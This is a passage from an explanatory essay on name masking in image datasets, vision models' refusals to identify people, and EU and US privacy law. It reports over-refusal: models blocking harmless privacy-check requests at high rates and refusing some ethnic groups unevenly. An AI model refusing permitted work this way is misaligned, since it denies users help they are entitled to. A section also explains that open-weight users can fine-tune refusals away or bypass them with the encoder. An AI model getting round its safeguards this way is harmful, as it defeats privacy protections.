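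When a model answers "I can't identify this person" about someone little known, it is often impossible to tell whether it is refusing or hasn't learned the name. To measure refusals separately, an auditor needs people whose names the model has certainly learned, such as the invented people proposed earlier for testing masked data. A high refusal rate for celebrities doesn't show that the model would also refuse to name a schoolteacher.

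### What refusals cost

Rules against identifying people can block requests that don't ask for a name. In *PriCBMs*, Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from a list the kinds of private content a picture contained. Someone might make this request to check a photograph before posting it. The table shows how often three models refused it on two collections of pictures.

| Model | VISPR | FineViP |
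|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.2% | 99.2% |

Pei and colleagues used these models through online services, so the refusals could come from the models or from the services' filters. Either way, they seem to block the wrong requests. Kimi K3 usually confirmed the names of famous faces but mostly refused to say whether a picture contained something private.

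Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. *VISTA* (2026) measured how often six older models refused questions about people in photographs. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent of questions about Asian people and 35.4 percent of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 percent of questions about Asian people and 49.1 percent of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2 percent of questions about any group.

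**Blind users.** A blind person who asks a model about a group photograph may learn only that three people are standing beside a table, when a sighted person would see which colleagues they are. OpenAI faced this problem when it worked with Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people understand their surroundings. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI said it was working on ways for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

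A description is useful, but it doesn't tell the user whether the person in the picture is their sister. Broad refusals also cause trouble, because a blind person may need help with private material, such as a letter or a medicine label. Wrong names are a greater risk to someone who can't check them. *VLMs Need Words* reports that InternVL3.5, asked four times about pictures of the singer Jimin, gave a wrong name every time.

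Software could name a blind user's friends and family without a model that has learned any names from the web. The user could keep a small gallery of labelled photographs on their own phone, showing only people who have agreed to it, and the software could compare new pictures with those. This would work even with an encoder trained on masked captions, if it matched faces well enough, and it wouldn't let the model name strangers.

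**Public figures.** A user may have a good reason to ask which politician is giving a speech, so a provider could allow names for well-known people only. But the system has to recognise a face before it can decide whether the person is famous enough, and it will sometimes mistake a private person for a celebrity. The provider also has to decide who counts as a public figure, and when. Ada Brook is a public figure in Aldermouth when she opens a library, but perhaps not when a stranger photographs her on holiday.

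Name masking like Google's makes no such exception, so a provider that wants its model to name politicians would have to leave their names in the captions or let the model look the names up elsewhere.

### Why refusals don't bind people who run open weights

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, change the rules and close the accounts of people who break them. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the company's filters or instructions. They can also fine-tune the copy on examples that answer the question until it stops refusing. In the tests by Pei and colleagues, the open models they ran on their own machines answered for every picture.

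Users can also match faces with the vision encoder alone, which bypasses the part of the model that writes refusals. For open models, protection has to come from the weights, so the developer has to mask names, hide faces or remove people before release. Later corrections don't reach copies people have already downloaded.

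## Whether masked data counts as anonymous, and what else privacy law asks

Masking the name in a caption rarely exempts a photograph from European privacy law, because people can often still work out who is in it. Masking can still help a developer justify using the picture. In the United States, more depends on who made the information public.

The main European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person. If the chemistry teacher from the earlier example lives in the EU, the legal question is whether she is still identifiable after masking. The caption of her photograph no longer names her, but it still mentions her school, her twin daughters and the 2019 Harbour Run.

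### When a person is identifiable

Under the GDPR, whether masked data counts as anonymous depends on whether a person can be identified by any means that the holder of the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out how to judge this for AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The relevant factors include the data itself, who can get hold of it, what other information is available, how much time and money it would take to identify someone, and the current technology.

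The teacher is identifiable by this test, since anyone can look up the school's staff page. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2024, after an EU body published a press release about a person without naming them. The Court examined whether readers could identify the person by combining the press release with information on the internet, as it recalls in a later judgment reproduced in the legal database Lexploria.

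A harder case is a picture of the same woman on an empty beach with the caption "PERSON at the beach". Only her face is left to identify her. Her colleagues would recognise her, and a face-search service might find her. If the dataset includes the picture's web address, anyone can open the original page and read her name.

The Court has held that a means of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. Opening a web page is legal and takes seconds, so a developer can't use this rule to call a dataset with web addresses anonymous. A company that deletes the addresses and keeps the pictures on its own servers can argue more strongly that strangers are not reasonably likely to use face search. European regulators have fined Clearview AI for its face-search service, which supports that argument. Even then, Hong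 and colleagues would treat the photograph as personal data, because somebody could recognise the face or match it with other data. A developer would be wise to assume that a clear portrait is personal data.

### Anonymous and pseudonymous data

Data is anonymous if nobody can reasonably identify the people in it. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Pseudonymous data can't be linked to a person without additional information, which the holder has to keep separately and protect. For example, a hospital pseudonymises its records when it replaces patients' names with numbers and locks away the list that matches the numbers to the names.

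In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whether pseudonymous data is always personal data. The case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It gave each comment a code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, nevertheless found that Deloitte had received personal data.

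The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling that pseudonymous data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because one holder may be able to identify the people in a file when another cannot. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets "personal data" the same way under that regulation and the GDPR.

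Applied to a masked image dataset, the ruling would probably work out like this:

| Who holds the data | What they have | Personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | masked pairs and the original captions | yes |
| A member of the public | masked pairs with web addresses | almost certainly |
| A researcher under contract | masked pairs without addresses | probably, if faces are clear |
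| A researcher under contract | only captions such as "PERSON at the beach" | probably not |

The comments Deloitte held would fall outside the law only if Deloitte could not reverse the SRB's measures or identify people by cross-checking with other data. The SRB had put the comments on a secure server that only a few Deloitte staff could use. Public image datasets have no such controls. The DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, had been downloaded about 2.2 million times by the time of Hong and colleagues' audit.

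Deleting the original captions would not solve the developer's problem either. The Court said that data that is impersonal in itself can become personal when its holder passes it to people who can identify someone. It is then personal for the recipients and, indirectly, for the holder.

A public dataset like Conceptual 12M may not even qualify as pseudonymous. The definition requires the holder to keep the identifying information separately, but each row of the dataset contains both the masked caption and the web address that leads to that information.

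The ruling also affects the duty to tell people how their data is used. The Court judged that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, before it replaced any names. A scraper likewise collects the teacher's name and photograph together and masks the name later. The comparison isn't exact, because the SRB got its data directly from the people concerned. For data from other sources, the GDPR waives individual notice if it would take disproportionate effort, but the developer must publish the information instead.

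### When a face photograph becomes biometric data

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. To use such data, a developer needs a justification from a short list, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research.

Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow unique identification. Hong and colleagues often call face photographs biometric data without this condition, which is too broad. Storing the teacher's photograph doesn't make it biometric data, and drawing a box around her face probably doesn't either, but computing a template of her face to compare with a labelled gallery does.

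Training a general vision encoder is harder to classify. Its embeddings can match faces (as described in the section on why models can still name people), but the developer doesn't normally use them for that. The embeddings probably become biometric data for anyone who does use them to match faces.

Masking a name has no effect on this question, and it leaves other sensitive information in place. The caption from CommonPool about a student at a queer event would still suggest the student's sexual orientation if "PERSON" replaced the name, and the newspaper's web address would still lead to the name. The GDPR makes an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the exception doesn't cover a picture that a friend posted. The student gave the newspaper an interview, but may not have expected anyone to use the photograph for anything else.

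**The ban on scraping faces.** Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping face images from the internet or security cameras. The ban doesn't cover a dataset for training captioning models merely because the pictures contain faces. A company would be much more likely to break it by cutting the faces out of such a dataset and linking them to names from the original pages.

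### How masking can make a use lawful

If masked pairs are still personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for using them. Consent is one, but nobody can realistically ask millions of strangers for it. Developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, which requires them to pass three tests:

1. They have a lawful, clearly defined and real interest, such as building an assistant that can describe pictures.
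2. They need the data for this, and no less intrusive way would work.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh their own.

Masking helps with the third test. The EDPB lists replacing names and email addresses with fake ones as a possible safeguard, especially when the model doesn't need the real content, and gives language-model training as an example. For pictures, this works only if a person's fake name changes from caption to caption, as the section on detecting names explains.

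The GDPR requires developers to use no more personal data than necessary, and the EDPB warns against counting a measure that the law already requires as an additional safeguard. If a model doesn't need names, as some developers say of theirs, masking them may be a legal obligation, and the developer would need something more to show that its interests outweigh the rights of the people in the data.

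In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. One of several points in Meta's favour was that the data would not contain direct identifiers such as users' names, email addresses and postal addresses. Meta had also announced its plans in advance and let users object. The court still weighed Meta's interests against those of its users, which it would not have needed to do if removing the identifiers had made the posts anonymous.

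The decision came in urgent proceedings, so it isn't a final ruling on the whole dispute. It also helps Meta more than it would help a developer who scrapes the open web. Meta can send its users a notice, whereas the developers of an image dataset have no contact with the chemistry teacher.

Regulators outside the EU also treat masking as a safeguard. A 2024 guide from South Korea's privacy commission on using publicly available personal data for AI lists deleting or de-identifying personal data among the measures a developer can take. Canada's privacy commissioners advised developers of generative AI in 2023 to use anonymised, synthetic or de-identified data where they don't need personal information.

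### Whether the trained model is anonymous

Even if a developer keeps the dataset private, the EDPB considers a published model anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data, or obtain it by querying the model, is insignificant. This has to hold for every person, so a low average rate is not enough. A model trained on masked captions fails this test if it can still name a few people whose names the detector missed.

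A developer could show a regulator the results of the identity inference tests described earlier as evidence. But those tests measure only whether a model can name someone, while personal data includes any information about an identifiable person. A model that can't name the teacher may still connect her face with her school.

Wrong answers can matter too, because the opinion covers inaccurate personal data that someone gets from a model. A model that confidently calls the teacher by another woman's name has arguably produced false information about her.

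How much testing a regulator expects may depend on who can use the model. The EDPB contrasts a model that only a company's employees can use with a public one, which strangers can attack in many ways. Models with published weights are public, and their developers can't rely on refusals because users can remove them.

A regulator that finds a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer or order it to delete part or all of the dataset, or the model itself. When deciding which penalty is proportionate, the regulator can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Other companies that use the model also have to check where it came from.

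If a developer can prove its model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the developer broke the law when collecting the data. A regulator can still act against the collection. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts, so a judge could decide these questions differently.

### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Two of them matter for masked data, and neither was law in early December 2026.

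The first would have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. A company with masked photographs could have argued more easily that the GDPR didn't apply to it. The EU's privacy regulators objected, and in October 2026 the member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, decided to keep the present definition. The governments also want to add rules on pseudonymisation.

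The second change, the Commission's proposed Article 88c, would confirm in the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. According to a Council of the EU document, its safeguards would include an unconditional right to object. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of the governments' position explicitly rejected the article, but in October the governments accepted a version of it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, so the article would mainly settle a disputed point.

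The Council's position would also allow some use of sensitive data for AI training, with new safeguards. That could matter more for image datasets, because ordinary photographs can reveal someone's religion, ethnic origin or health.

The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October. A developer who masks data now should plan for the current definition, which both the Court and the governments support.

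### California, Oregon and Illinois

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so state laws matter more. Hong and colleagues explain that California's law covers for-profit businesses that meet at least one of several conditions, such as annual revenue above $25 million. Oregon's law sets no minimum revenue. It applies to organisations, including many non-profits, that handle data about at least 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if they earn more than a quarter of their revenue from selling data.

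Both laws exempt publicly available information. This includes government records, information from widely distributed media, and anything the organisation reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. California's exemption does not cover information the person shared with a restricted audience, or biometric information a business collected without the person's knowledge.

The result for the teacher depends on where her picture appeared:

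- **A newspaper's website** probably counts as widely distributed media, so the picture would be exempt even with her name in the caption.
- **Her own public profile** is also likely to be exempt, because she made the picture public herself.
- **A friend's page** is less clear, since the friend made that choice for her.
- **A page behind a login** should not be exempt.

Hong and colleagues argue that a scraper can't claim a reasonable belief about any of this, because it collects billions of pictures without checking who posted them or for whom. The argument is strong for personal profiles and forums but weaker for news photographs, because the media exemption doesn't depend on the person's wishes. Courts may also read the exemption more broadly than the auditors do.

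They also say that a developer would need consent in Oregon to use any child's data, even from a public website. But by their own account, that law doesn't count publicly available information as personal data, so a developer could argue that the consent rule doesn't apply to it.

Masking matters in these states mainly because both laws also exempt de-identified data. California defines this as data that can't reasonably be used to infer information about a particular person or be linked to them. A photograph of a recognisable face would have trouble meeting that standard even with the person's name masked.

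Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 excludes photographs but covers scans of face geometry, and it requires private companies to get written consent before they collect such a scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Act therefore treats storing the teacher's photograph very differently from running face recognition on it.

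| Law | When it covers the teacher's photograph | Effect of masking her name |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | when anyone can reasonably identify her | rarely removes it from the law, but helps justify its use |
| California and Oregon | when a covered organisation uses it and no exemption applies | matters only if the rest can't reasonably be linked to her |
| Illinois | when a company scans the geometry of her face | none |
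| AI Act's scraping ban | when someone scrapes faces to build a recognition database | none |

### Opting out of a dataset without names

An opt-out lets people ask a developer to leave them out of a dataset. Hugging Face, the site that distributes CommonPool, works with a tool from the company Spawning AI that lets people search for their data and have it removed. LAION-5B came with a text search of its images.

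Masking makes such a search much harder. If the teacher types her name into a search of the masked captions, she will find nothing and may conclude that she isn't in the dataset. She could search in other ways, but each has a drawback:

| What she searches with | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Her name | works only if the developer kept the original captions |
| A web address | misses copies on other websites |
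| A copy of the photograph | misses her other photographs |
| Her face | requires face templates for the other people in the dataset |
| "Chemistry teacher" and her school | works only if the caption still has these details |

Searching by face would find the most pictures, but the developer would have to scan the faces of strangers who have not consented. Trying to honour her request could therefore create a new legal problem under the GDPR and the Illinois law.

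The simplest improvement is to process opt-outs before masking. The EDPB suggests a list where people can object before collection starts by giving information that identifies them on particular websites. The developer could check these names against the original captions, drop the matching pairs and then mask the rest. For a common name like John Smith, the list would also need page addresses, or the developer would remove many other people's data.

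Early objections don't help people who learn about the dataset later. For them, the developer could keep a protected index that links names to rows. The index would make the masked data clearly personal in the developer's hands, but data with recognisable faces is almost certainly personal already. The more serious drawback is that a leak of the index would undo the masking.

The GDPR partly covers this problem. Under Article 11, a developer doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to identify people who might make requests. If it can show that it can't identify someone, it doesn't have to give them access to their data or delete it, unless they provide information that lets it identify them. The teacher could do this by sending the web address of her picture. Article 11 doesn't suspend the right to object, but the developer still has to find her picture to act on an objection.

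Website owners can object too, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists what crawlers should leave alone. Common Crawl follows these files, but CommonPool's snapshots date from before many sites began to block AI crawlers. The script that downloads the pictures ignores robots.txt and follows only instructions attached to individual images. Hong and colleagues also found that one website, the source of about 0.4 percent of the sample, now requires a login. At that rate, around 50 million pairs in the full dataset come from that site, and the dataset still includes their captions.

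Opting out of one dataset also doesn't remove data from copies that people have already downloaded or change models they have already trained. Not every curator accepts responsibility, either. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its creators answered that the website hosting the images was responsible.

### Whether developers should scrape personal data at all

People who defend scraping with filters and opt-outs argue that it is proportionate. They say a general image model needs examples from many people but doesn't depend on any one person's data. If the developer masks names, hides faces and removes anyone who objects, each person faces a small risk, while the model can be useful to millions. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that supports the EU proposals, also argues that an organisation that can't realistically identify someone shouldn't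 have to meet all of the GDPR's requirements, and that lighter rules would encourage pseudonymisation.

This is a good reason to reward effective masking, but current law already does so when it weighs the two sides' interests. Without a strict test, an exemption for masked data would also reward developers whose detectors work badly.

The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) accepts that legitimate interest can be a valid basis if developers apply the three tests correctly. It objects to Article 88c because companies could read the article as a presumption that large-scale reuse is legal, which would make the right to object ineffective. The privacy group noyb goes further in *AI* (2026), which calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". For image datasets, the strongest objection is that a right to object is of little use to people who don't know they are in the data and can't search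 it for images of themselves.

Hong and colleagues want American states to narrow the definition of "publicly available". Under their draft text, scraped personal data would lose the exemption for publicly available data unless the developer showed that the person had made it public without restriction, knew about and intended unlimited reuse, and had used a website whose terms allowed scraping. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits, and meeting it would be almost impossible for ordinary web pages, which seems to be the intention.

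The drawback is that the rule could apply beyond AI training. Search engines also collect personal data automatically and on a large scale, as did the audit itself. Academic auditors may fall outside some state laws, but a legislature would do better to write an explicit exception for search, archives and research. Hong and colleagues also ask state attorneys general to enforce the existing exemption more strictly, which would not require a new law.

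The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, whose work Hong and colleagues review, argue that mass scraping itself violates nearly every traditional privacy principle, including notice, consent and a defined purpose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why public information can still deserve protection. Under this theory, whether a use is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. A teacher whose picture is on a school page would expect parents to see it, but not a company to train a model on it.

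Masking addresses part of this criticism. Hartzog values "practical obscurity", the protection people have when information about them is public but scattered and hard to find. A dataset that nobody can search by name preserves more of that obscurity than one with full captions. But the people in it still haven't consented, so anyone who considers consent essential will reject a masked dataset too.

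A strict consent rule might leave the largest collections of face photographs with the companies that already have them, because large social networks can ask billions of users for consent, while universities and small companies can't. The GDPR doesn't make consent the only option, which helps small developers but also allows the disputes over legitimate interest.

Some people want models to recognise public figures, for instance to help an archivist label thousands of pictures of politicians. The EDPB acknowledges that AI can support access to information, which is a fundamental right in the EU. But it says that a model designed to give personal data about people in its training set can't be anonymous. If a developer deliberately kept politicians' names for this purpose, the GDPR would therefore cover the model as well as the dataset.

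It would be easier to defend masking every name and looking faces up in a labelled gallery of current officeholders, because the developer could correct the gallery or remove people from it without retraining the model. The face lookup would still be biometric identification, so it would need its own legal justification.
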